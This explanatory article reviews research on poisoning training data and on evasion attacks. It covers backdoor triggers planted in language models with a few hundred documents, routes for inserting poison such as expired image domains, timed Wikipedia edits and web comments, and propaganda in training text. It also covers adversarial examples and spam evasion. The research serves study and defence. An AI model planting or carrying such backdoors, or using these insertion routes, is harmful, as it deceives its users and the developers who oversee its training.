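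Souly and colleagues tested a much wider range of dataset sizes by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial language model, to answer in German when a trigger was present. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The poison rate needed for success fell about a hundredfold as the dataset grew. The researchers fitted a formula to these runs in which the required number of poisoned examples grows roughly as log log n, where n is the dataset size. Other formulas might fit as well, but any growth over this range was clearly slow.

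### Is 250 a general threshold?

The number 250 applies to one trigger, one behaviour and one way of training. Even in the German experiment, the number of examples needed with a dataset of 1,000 ranged from 20 to 90, depending on the learning rate. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs with a different behaviour. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned, and backdoors became common at about 1,000. The number needed was higher than 250, but these runs still support the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

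In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that only made models write gibberish. They chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. A second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, gradually weakened as they continued training on clean text.

The researchers did not test whether backdoors survive realistic safety training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. They did run a small simulation, training models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero in one model and below 30% in another.

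Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested survival more directly by planting a backdoor for a more complicated behaviour during the initial training of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then putting the models through several later stages of training on clean data. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the backdoor survived and was stronger in the larger models. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, the model showed the behaviour at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of the test prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, but it suggests that a more complicated backdoor may need thousands of documents or more to work reliably after later training.

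### Can one record plant a backdoor?

One poisoned record can be enough to attack a linear model if the record is large. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves this for an attacker who has never seen the clean records and knows only general facts, such as how many there are, how large they can be and how the model learns from them.

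Consider a classifier with weights f, which gives an input x the score f·x and predicts class +1 if the score is at least zero. Training minimises

½‖f‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y f·x)

The first term penalises large weights, and C sets how much the training records count relative to this penalty. The attacker chooses a direction u and adds one record of length r in that direction, labelled +1.

The simplest case is a direction that the clean data never uses, such as a pixel that is black in every picture. Only the penalty and the false record affect the weight w in this direction, so training minimises

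½w² + C max(0, 1 − wr)

The false record pushes w upwards with a force of Cr, and the penalty pushes it back with a force of w. If r is greater than 1/√C, w grows until wr = 1, which gives the false record a score of 1. Adding a trigger of B times the false record to any other input then raises that input's score by B. If no clean input scores below −B, the model assigns every input with this trigger to class +1. This calculation does not involve the number of clean records. The model's answers to clean inputs do not change, because those inputs have no component in the direction u.

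An attacker who knows of no unused direction can pick one at random. With many features, a random direction is nearly at right angles to most records, but small overlaps remain. Suppose that n clean records have a length of at most R and that the cosine of the angle between each record and u is smaller than τ in magnitude. Each can then push against the attacker with a force of up to CτR, so the false record must satisfy

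Cr > 1/r + CnτR

Solving for r gives the condition in the theorem:

r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

For a large dataset, the required length is roughly nτR, so it grows in proportion to n if τ stays fixed. With 10,000 clean records and 3,000 features, a random direction will almost certainly allow a τ of 0.1. To guarantee success, the attacker would then need a record about 1,000 times as long as the longest clean one.

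The attacker therefore uses fewer poisoned records but gives them larger values, like the single false record at (100, 0) in the line example. Almost any check would flag such a record, and it could not exist in data whose features have fixed limits. Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave detection out of their analysis.

The guarantee covers the worst case, in which every clean record counteracts the attack as strongly as possible. In tests on seven real datasets, much smaller false records than the guarantee requires were enough. For spam messages, small colour photographs and voice measurements from people with Parkinson's disease, the false record was no longer than the longest clean one. It could still look odd, since a random direction in a set of photographs looks like noise. The trigger for the photographs was also about four times as long as the longest clean photograph.

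### Why can the number matter more than the share?

The usual explanation is that clean data contains nothing to contradict a rare trigger. In the earlier loan example, only loans with amounts ending in 37 affect the weight the model gives this trigger. Adding a million ordinary loans makes each false loan a smaller part of the average loss, but a pass through the larger archive also takes more training steps, so the false loans' total effect on the weight is about the same.

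A penalty on large weights can change this. If the lender fixes the penalty relative to the average loss, the false loans lose influence as the archive grows. Peinemann and colleagues fix the penalty relative to the sum of the losses, so adding loans without the trigger does not reduce the false loans' influence.

If the explanation is right, the poisoned share of the data should matter again when the trigger also occurs in honest data. Suppose that one honest loan in 1,000 ends in 37, that all of these loans default, and that the broker plants 100 false loans that end in 37 and are repaid. An archive of 10,000 honest loans contains 10 of these defaults, so the false loans outnumber them by 10 to 1. An archive of a million contains 1,000, ten times the number of false loans, and the broker would need 10,000 false loans to restore the original ratio. An attack on general accuracy faces this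 problem throughout the dataset, because ordinary records keep training the model towards the right answer.

Medical misinformation may be an intermediate case. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues added false medical statements to a language model's training text. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, misinformation making up 0.001% of the data increased harmful answers by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests did not change. The effect may have been modest because the attack did not rely on a rare trigger and accurate medical text could contradict the false statements. The poison rate was about six times that of 250 documents in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. But a result for one poison rate does not show whether a larger training set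 would have required more false documents.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that the success of one kind of covert influence on language models depended on the percentage of poisoned data, not the number of poisoned examples. This is consistent with the explanation if ordinary examples counteract that influence, as they do with general damage.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean examples without the trigger can make a backdoor stronger. This result is harder to reconcile with the explanation that such examples are merely irrelevant, since adding them would then leave the backdoor unchanged.

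In one experiment, researchers trained a small network on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". The training data also included correctly labeled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they added the patch to new pictures of these four digits, the network called 9.8% of them a 7. They then added 9,000 clean, correctly labeled pictures of the digits 0 to 4 to the training set, and the figure rose to 60.5%. The network almost never made this mistake on pictures without the patch.

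An invented linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the shape of a digit from 0 to 4 enters the model with a strength of 3 and the patch with a strength of 1, and that a poisoned picture needs a total score of 1 to count as a 7. If u is the weight on the shape and v is the weight on the patch, the model must satisfy 3u + v = 1. The solution with the smallest sum of squared weights is u = 0.3 and v = 0.1, so the patch adds only 0.1 to the score of a picture of an 8. If the training data also includes clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4, which must score 0, then u must be 0 and only the patch can account for the false label. This makes v equal to 1, so the patch adds ten times as much to the score as before.

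However, clean data cannot make up for too few poisoned examples. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained a language model to answer requests from a user called Michael with bird names that had gone out of use since the nineteenth century. When they used 600 of these examples alone, at most 10% of the model's answers to Michael's other questions sounded like a nineteenth-century person's. That share rose to 77.3% when they added 20,000 examples in which other users got bird names still in use. It was 7.7% when a training set of the same total size included only 100 examples with the old names.

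These results also suggest that training a model on only the suspicious examples is an unreliable way to test them. The model may show no backdoor, even though the same examples would create one when mixed with clean data.

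## Can attackers get poisoned data into real training sets, and have they?

In almost all of the experiments described so far, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves, but a real attacker has to find a way to insert it. Several studies show that outsiders could get false material into datasets collected from the web, sometimes cheaply. There is much less evidence that anyone has changed a working model this way.

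### Buying part of a dataset

Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that the picture a user receives depends on who owns the address at the time. An attacker can take over an address by buying its domain name after the previous owner's lease lapses. In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million pictures, 0.71% were at expired domains. For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01% of the list, or about 40,000 pictures.

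To find out whether anyone still downloaded such lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten collections and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M, left the captions unchanged, and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified the chosen target picture as intended 60% of the time.

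Their second route was Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic copies of it, and a false edit that is present when the copy is made stays in the copy even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later. Articles were copied in a predictable order, so the researchers could usually estimate when an article would be copied to within half an hour. They combined this with records of how quickly editors undo bad edits, and calculated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. Across other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker far below these shares. The 6.5% is easier to defend as the chance that a single well-timed edit would get into the copy.

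Some of these weaknesses have since become harder to exploit. Six of the ten image collections now publish a cryptographic hash for each picture, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and the most popular download tool has an option to check it. The check blocks the attack but also rejects pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. In one 2018 collection, 2.9 million pictures were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three collections that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the copying process.

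### Comments that end up in training text

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a route that requires no purchase: the comment sections of other people's websites. They used pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web from which many developers take training text, and estimated the chance that a comment would reach the final dataset. It is the product of three rates:

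0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Of 181,857 crawled pages, 3.4% had comments. When the researchers replaced real comments with their own text, 71.9% of the insertions survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those were on pages that then passed the filters for format, language and quality. The overall chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page gets text into the dataset is therefore about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a simple backdoor. At 0.13%, getting that many into the dataset would take roughly 190,000 attempts.

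The filters mostly stopped the poison because they reject most pages. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%.

The researchers simulated all of this on archived pages and made test postings only on their own private sites. The 3.4% therefore counts pages that display comments, many of which would not accept one from a stranger. In a larger count by Graf and colleagues, only 23% of the pages with comments had a form that worked without an account. Counting only those pages lowers the overall chance to about 0.03% and raises the number of attempts to roughly 820,000. Moderators would presumably also remove some comments.

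The figure of 250 documents also fits comments poorly, because Souly and colleagues used whole documents of around 1,700 tokens, while the inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. Some developers also now have a language model rewrite web pages before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this step, only 1.2% of gibberish insertions and 6.7% of the trigger phrases in another attack survived, compared with 65.3% of ordinary-sounding claims that one company was better than another. Comments therefore seem more useful to attackers for inserting slanted claims than for planting backdoors.

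Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they did not work as a way to insert poisoned data. The researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages, because the content loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts. Even when they opened 10,000 pages in a real browser, none of the text they could extract was written by an advertiser.

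Graf and colleagues tested whether slanted claims in web text would affect language models trained on it. One such claim was that Boeing is better than Airbus. After this training, they fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. They then compared the probability a model gave to a statement favouring the promoted company with the probability it gave to the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to the promoted company's score.

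| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.1% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the higher poison rate, less than 15% of the effect remained in the two largest models after fine-tuning. At the lower rate, 14% and 21% remained, but each score comes from only 60 test questions, so a remaining effect of one or two points may be due to chance.

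Even the lower rate, 0.001% of the roughly 52 billion tokens used to train the largest model, amounts to roughly 10,000 comments of the length tested. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, getting that many into the training set would take almost eight million attempts. The study shows that comments can get through, but a campaign large enough to produce the measured effects would be much bigger than one would expect from the figure of 190,000.

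### Spam reports and a chatbot called Tay

The clearest record of a deliberate attack on a predictive model's training data comes from Google. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", hoping the filter would learn from the false labels. Google ran the filter and could see the reports, so there is little reason to doubt that the attempts took place. But Bursztein doesn't say how many of the false labels entered the training data, or whether the filter let more spam through afterwards.

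False feedback can do harm without poisoning a model. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star reviews to push down the ranking of CNN's app. A ranking based on average ratings would fall whether or not any model learned from the reviews.

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, is perhaps the most famous supposed case of poisoning. It began posting racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours, as BBC's *Tay* reports. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack" that exploited a vulnerability, but did not disclose the vulnerability. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016), some of the messages were users' own words, which they had asked Tay to repeat, and this involves no learning. Others were Tay's own replies, which may have resulted from training on users' messages,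 but the public accounts don't establish this.

### When a chatbot only reads the false page

Many recent stories about poisoned chatbots concern search results. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim within 24 hours. That is almost certainly too fast for new training, despite the article's title. The chatbots probably found the page through a web search and summarised it.

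A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI posted a hoax that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and for a time DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated it to users. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes the model as having absorbed the story, but the summary was probably repeating a web page, which can happen without any change to the model.

These incidents can mislead many people, but they are easier to undo than poisoned training data. A chatbot's operator can block a bad website, but if a model has already been trained on the site's text, the effect stays in its weights even after the page is gone. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, argues that only full retraining can then fix the model. That is probably too strong, because ordinary fine-tuning removed much of the slant from Graf and colleagues'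 larger models.

### Propaganda in the training text

DFRLab investigated the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of articles. DFRLab believes the network is almost certainly meant to influence language models. Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, a tiny part of an archive of billions of pages. Developers also filter the archive before training on it, so an article in the archive may not reach a training set. DFRLab could not test whether the articles had affected a model, because the large model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text only up to December 2023, before the network published most of the articles.

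The researchers could test for older propaganda. When they gave the model the opening of a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT, which made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The completion and the archived copies are good evidence that the article was in the training data, but they don't show that the model gave worse answers about Ukraine. The same method recovered nothing from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites.

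The strongest evidence that propaganda has affected models concerns China. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compared state-coordinated news with CulturaX, an open training dataset. It found matches in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64% of the total, and in up to 24% of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Commercial models completed distinctive phrases from this news 3–10% of the time, so they were probably trained on it too.

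The researchers then gave an open model additional training on state-coordinated news. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. Commercial models were similarly slanted. Human judges, who did not know which answer was which, found the answer to a Chinese question more favourable than the answer to the same question in English 75.3% of the time. The experiment shows that such training can cause the slant, but not how much of the slant in commercial models came from state media, because Chinese and English texts differ in many other ways.

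This isn't necessarily poisoning either, because the Chinese government scripts news mainly for human readers. One of the researchers, Brandon Stewart, told Princeton SPIA (2026) that states' efforts to shape discourse can influence models "sometimes unintentionally". A developer who collected Chinese web text faithfully would still collect its slant. In that respect, the scripted news is more like an accidental bias in the data than the Pravda network is.

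### Artists and saboteurs

Nightshade is a tool that lets artists alter their pictures slightly before posting them, so that an image generator trained on the pictures learns the wrong meaning for a word. People downloaded it 250,000 times within five days of its release (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Anti-AI in the Wild*). In laboratory tests by its developers, fewer than 100 altered pictures could spoil the output of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL for a chosen prompt. Later studies found that protections of this kind weaken when model developers adapt their training methods or simply enlarge the pictures beforehand.

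With that many downloads, some altered pictures have very likely ended up in training sets. But the download count doesn't show how many pictures artists altered, who collected them, or whether they have changed any released image generator.

Poison Fountain, which appeared around the start of 2026, is an open attempt to damage AI models. Website owners who join send visiting crawlers to a service that generates faulty text and computer code. Citing an anonymous source, Futurism reported at the launch that the project's members worked for major American AI companies. Zhang and colleagues checked 322 of the service's documents by hand and found that 68% contained at least one invented fact, misused command or logical error.

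They then looked for it in Common Crawl. Between January and June 2026, the archive stored 564 different documents from three anti-AI projects that people had disclosed on Reddit. Fourteen came from Poison Fountain, and most of the rest came from Nepenthes, a "tarpit" that traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense, mainly to waste their time. All three sources were sites run by the tools' developers. The one independent Poison Fountain site on the researchers' list did not appear in the archive.

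Filtering would not reliably have stopped the faulty material. A public pipeline for selecting computer code accepted 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code, because it checks a program's form but not whether it works. However, that pipeline takes its code from public repositories, so someone would first have to upload the faulty code to one. Acceptance rates for text ranged from 0.1% to 50.8%, depending on the pipeline.

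Zhang and colleagues also searched part of FineWeb, a public training dataset, and found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents. FineWeb's text ends in June 2025, so it could not contain anything from Poison Fountain. The researchers did not train a model on any of this material, and AI companies do not publish what their crawlers collect.

Poison Fountain's errors have no trigger in common, so their effect should depend mainly on their share of the data, which is tiny in Common Crawl. For that reason, the 14 documents are not comparable to the 250 that can plant a backdoor.

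### Are smaller datasets easier targets?

An attack on general accuracy needs far fewer false records when the dataset is small. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes spam filter useless. In an archive of 10,000 loans, 1% is 100 records, while in LAION-400M it is four million pictures, more than an attacker could have controlled by buying every expired domain on the list.

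Small shared collections can also be older and less well maintained. FaceScrub is a 2014 list of about 100,000 photographs of faces, and 4.51% of them were at expired domains. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, compared with 0.05% of LAION-400M. FaceScrub was published with hashes, but nearly all of the tools people used to download it did not check them.

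Anyone can put up a web page, but only a lender's staff and customers can add records to its archive. Pooled medical records, such as the warfarin data, fall in between, because a single dishonest contributor could supply enough false records to do damage. With sensors, the attacker may not need access to the data at all. In Homeland Security Newswire's *How Poisoned Data Can Trick AI*, computer scientists give the hypothetical example of someone shining a red laser at a railway camera for 30 days, until the system learns to classify an empty platform as occupied. They describe poisoning of physical infrastructure as rare.

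TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that models in hospitals, banks and government are more attractive targets because they often use narrower data and have fewer security checks. That is plausible, but the article gives no figures.

### How often does poisoning happen?

Nobody has measured how often attackers poison real training sets. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They had looked for one by searching two image collections for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In the smaller collection they found one such domain, whose new owner was a speculator showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, more than four million domains served at least one altered picture. The researchers checked a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none of those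 they checked appeared malicious. This is better evidence than a lack of reports, but it covers only one kind of attack on two datasets.

A lack of reports means little if few attacks would ever come to light. Suppose that each attack has a chance d of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that k attacks all stay hidden is

(1 − d)ᵏ

If d, the chance that an attack comes to light, is 50%, five attacks would all stay hidden only 3% of the time, so the absence of known attacks would be good evidence that there had been fewer than five. If d is 5%, 20 attacks would all stay hidden 36% of the time, and it would take 59 attacks to bring that chance below 5%.

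For backdoors and targeted attacks, which ordinary tests usually miss, d is probably low. Outsiders can seldom inspect the training data. Poison Fountain generates a new document for every request, so a developer can't search for copies of a known one. A company that discovered an attack might also prefer not to announce it. Attacks on general accuracy are easier to notice, at least for the model's owner, so the lack of reports is somewhat stronger evidence about how often they happen. The owner may still attribute the errors to bad data or a change in the cases, though.

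## Can altered inputs mislead a model whose training data is clean?

Evasion means altering the input to a trained model to mislead it. It works partly because even clean training data contain faint patterns that models rely on and attackers can easily change.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose a bank's model uses 1,000 features to tell honest payments from fraudulent ones. Each feature averages +0.05 for honest payments and −0.05 for fraudulent ones, and varies independently around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Guessing from the sign of a single feature would be right only 52% of the time. The model multiplies each feature by 0.01, adds the results, and approves a payment if this score is above zero. Honest payments score 0.5 on average and fraudulent ones −0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.32 within each group, so the model is right 94% of the time.

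A fraudster now raises every feature by 0.1. No single change is noticeable, since the features normally vary by ten times as much, but together the changes raise the score by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.0. The typical fraudulent payment's score rises from −0.5 to +0.5, and the model approves 94% of fraudulent payments.

The changes work because they all push the score in the same direction. If the fraudster moved each feature up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the score would typically shift by about 0.03. A model that is accurate despite random errors can therefore still be misled by deliberately chosen ones.

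Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument for any linear score. If n weights have an average size of m, changing each feature by ε can shift the score by εmn, which grows with the number of features even though no single change gets larger. *Adversarial examples* are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model misjudge them. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the change per feature that exactly reverses a score s:

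2|s| / Σ|wᵢ|

For the typical payment this is 2 × 0.5 / 10, or 0.1.

A neural network has no fixed weight for each feature, but the attacker can instead calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x, which shows how the loss would respond to a slightly brighter or darker pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues then move every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

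On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, this attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, although people could still read them. An ε of 0.007 was enough to change a network's answer for a photograph. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable to altered inputs because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. If the linear explanation were right, an image and its altered version should lie in the same region where the network is exactly linear. They lay in different regions, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The linear explanation shows how small changes can add up, but it does not explain why a network would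 rely on faint patterns.

### Are the fragile patterns real?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks rely on these patterns because they are truly predictive. For a label y of +1 or −1, they call a feature f useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive after the worst alteration the attacker is allowed to make. In the payment example, the average is 0.05 for every feature and an alteration of 0.1 lowers it to −0.05, so the features are useful but not robust.

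Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs in ten classes:

1. Train an ordinary network on the normal pictures.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training picture, and alter the picture slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Label the altered picture with the wrong class.
4. Train a new network on only these pictures, then test it on normal ones.

The new training set looks mislabeled to a person. A picture of a dog might be labeled "cat", for example. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of normal test pictures correctly when the wrong labels were chosen at random, and 43.7% when every picture of a given class got the same wrong label. Random guessing would score 10%, and a network trained normally scored 95.3%.

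The second version is more striking because the visible content is misleading. If the network had learned to call anything that looks like a dog a cat, it would have failed on normal dogs. It could do well only if the faint patterns added in step 2 also occur in normal pictures of the class named on the label.

These patterns keep working on new pictures until somebody tampers with the pictures, so an ordinary test set gives no reason to distrust them. The lender's product code, by contrast, stopped predicting anything once the model was used on new applicants. An attacker who tampers with the pictures can turn a sound correlation into a spurious one.

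Several researchers objected, and the original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that step 2 also adds faint traces of robust features. A linear model that used only robust features scored 23.5% after training on the randomly labeled set, so part of the result for that set probably does come from such traces. After training on the systematically labeled set, it scored 6.8%, worse than guessing. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had built the second set to rule out this explanation.

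Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed alterations that fooled one network but not ten others trained for the same task. They fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary alterations. A network trained on pictures altered this way and given systematically wrong labels scored 2.5% on normal pictures, so the alterations contained no useful pattern. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of a single network. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never claimed otherwise. They argue that removing the quirks would not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples.

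How common each kind is seems to depend on the strength of the attack. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) checked whether alterations that fooled one network also affected four others trained in the same way. When each pixel could change by up to 3 levels out of 255, about 40% of the successful alterations hardly affected the others, compared with only 0.2% at 8 levels. They also repeated the original experiment and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%.

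*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later disputed whether fragile features count as real ones. Li and colleagues made one version of CIFAR-10 with only robust features and another with only fragile ones, then compared ordinary training with three methods that learn from pictures without labels. In the worst case across these three methods, the robust features gave 79% of the accuracy obtained from full pictures and the fragile ones gave 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are more like shortcuts tied to one way of training. Fragile features still predict the labels of normal pictures, but these results suggest that they carry little other information about what the pictures show.

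### Innocent words in spam

Attackers can use an even simpler method against email filters. Many filters add up a weight for each word, positive if the word is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of honest mail. A spammer can leave the advertisement unchanged and append words with negative weights to lower the total.

Lowd and Meek tested this in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, using two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. One was naive Bayes, which estimates each word's weight separately, and the other was a form of logistic regression. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

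| How the spammer finds the words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Compares public texts with spam, sends no test messages | 112 | 149 |
| Sends about 3,000–4,000 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Sends about 60,000–70,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

Random dictionary words made the messages look more like spam, probably because spammers were already using such words. Logistic regression was the more accurate filter on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam, but it was easier to fool once the spammer could test it. It gave some words very large weights, so a few of those words could fool it.

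### Applicants who change their score

People also adapt to the models used to evaluate them. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) gives credit scores and academic tests as examples. Adapting need not involve a false statement or do any harm. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) calls a change *gaming* if it alters the prediction but not the outcome, and *improvement* if it alters both. Suppose an employer favours programmers who contribute to public software projects. Applicants who contribute more are improving if the work makes them more skilled, but gaming if skilled people merely tend to contribute more.

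In these theories, applicants make a change if it costs less than the approval is worth to them. Suppose approval is worth $1,000 to someone just below a lender's threshold. A short course that improves the education field costs $300, while raising their income enough would take $3,000 worth of effort. They will take the course, and if it has no effect on repayment, the lender approves a loan that is as risky as before. If the model used only income, this applicant would do nothing, but someone who valued approval at $4,000 would raise their income, which would also make them more likely to repay.

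In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) prove that a model that uses only causes of the outcome can classify every applicant correctly after applicants adapt to it. The proof assumes that applicants are willing to make large enough changes and that hidden factors matter only for borderline cases. These are strong assumptions, and Góis and colleagues tested the theory only on artificial data.

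However, Miller and colleagues show that using a non-causal feature can lead to improvement rather than gaming if the easiest way to change the feature is to change its cause. For example, an exam mark does not cause knowledge, but studying may be the easiest way to raise the mark. The effect of using a feature therefore depends on how hard it is to fake as well as on its causal role.

Shortcuts are often easy to fake because they have little to do with the outcome. Researchers showed that a classifier relied on a watermark by pasting it onto a picture of a car, and the same edit works as an evasion attack. Anyone who learns which cue a model depends on, whether from a published audit or by trial and error, knows what to alter. A planted trigger gives an attacker the same advantage, but exploiting a shortcut doesn't require tampering with the training data.

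### What happens when the model learns from altered inputs?

Many models retrain regularly on cases they have recently classified, so inputs altered to evade a model can later poison its training data. If a filter catches spam padded with innocent words and adds it to the training data, the label "spam" is correct, but the filter learns to associate those words more strongly with spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a test in which a filter trained on such messages became more likely to block legitimate mail. If padded spam gets through and the system records it as legitimate, the label is wrong too, and the filter learns to accept more of it.

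Retraining can also help, and it was the only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found. Under their strongest attack, naive Bayes blocked 87% less spam and logistic regression blocked more than 99% less. After retraining on padded spam, both filters blocked about as much as before the attack. But the spammer in this test kept using the same words, and Lowd and Meek could only hope that filters would retrain faster than spammers find new words.

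A lender can even learn from gamed applications, because it sees who repays. If people who took the short course default as often as before, the lender learns that the course does not affect repayment. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) develops this idea, and Shavit and colleagues show how a lender could try a series of scoring rules and learn from people's responses. The lender still bears the losses from defaults while it learns.

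Nakkiran points out that Ilyas and colleagues' experiment also implies a poisoning attack with correct labels. If an attacker slightly altered every CIFAR-10 training picture towards the next class in the list but kept its true label, the trained network should label unaltered pictures as the previous class 43.7% of the time. This follows from the earlier result by symmetry, so he did not need a new experiment.

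### Training on altered inputs

The most studied defence is *adversarial training*, which replaces the ordinary average loss with the loss after the worst allowed change δ to each input:

min over θ of (1/n) Σ max over δ of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

In the payment example, such training would reduce the model's reliance on the 1,000 faint features. Suppose one robust feature is right 85% of the time and the fraudster cannot change it. A model that uses only this feature is 85% accurate with or without an attack, while the original model's accuracy falls from 94% to 6% under attack. The defence lowers accuracy on unaltered payments by nine points.

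Crawford and colleagues measured a similar trade-off on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy at different limits on how much the attacker could change each pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Training | No attack | 3 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |

The protection weakens quickly once the attacker makes larger changes than the training allowed for. It may also fail against other kinds of change, such as rotating the picture.

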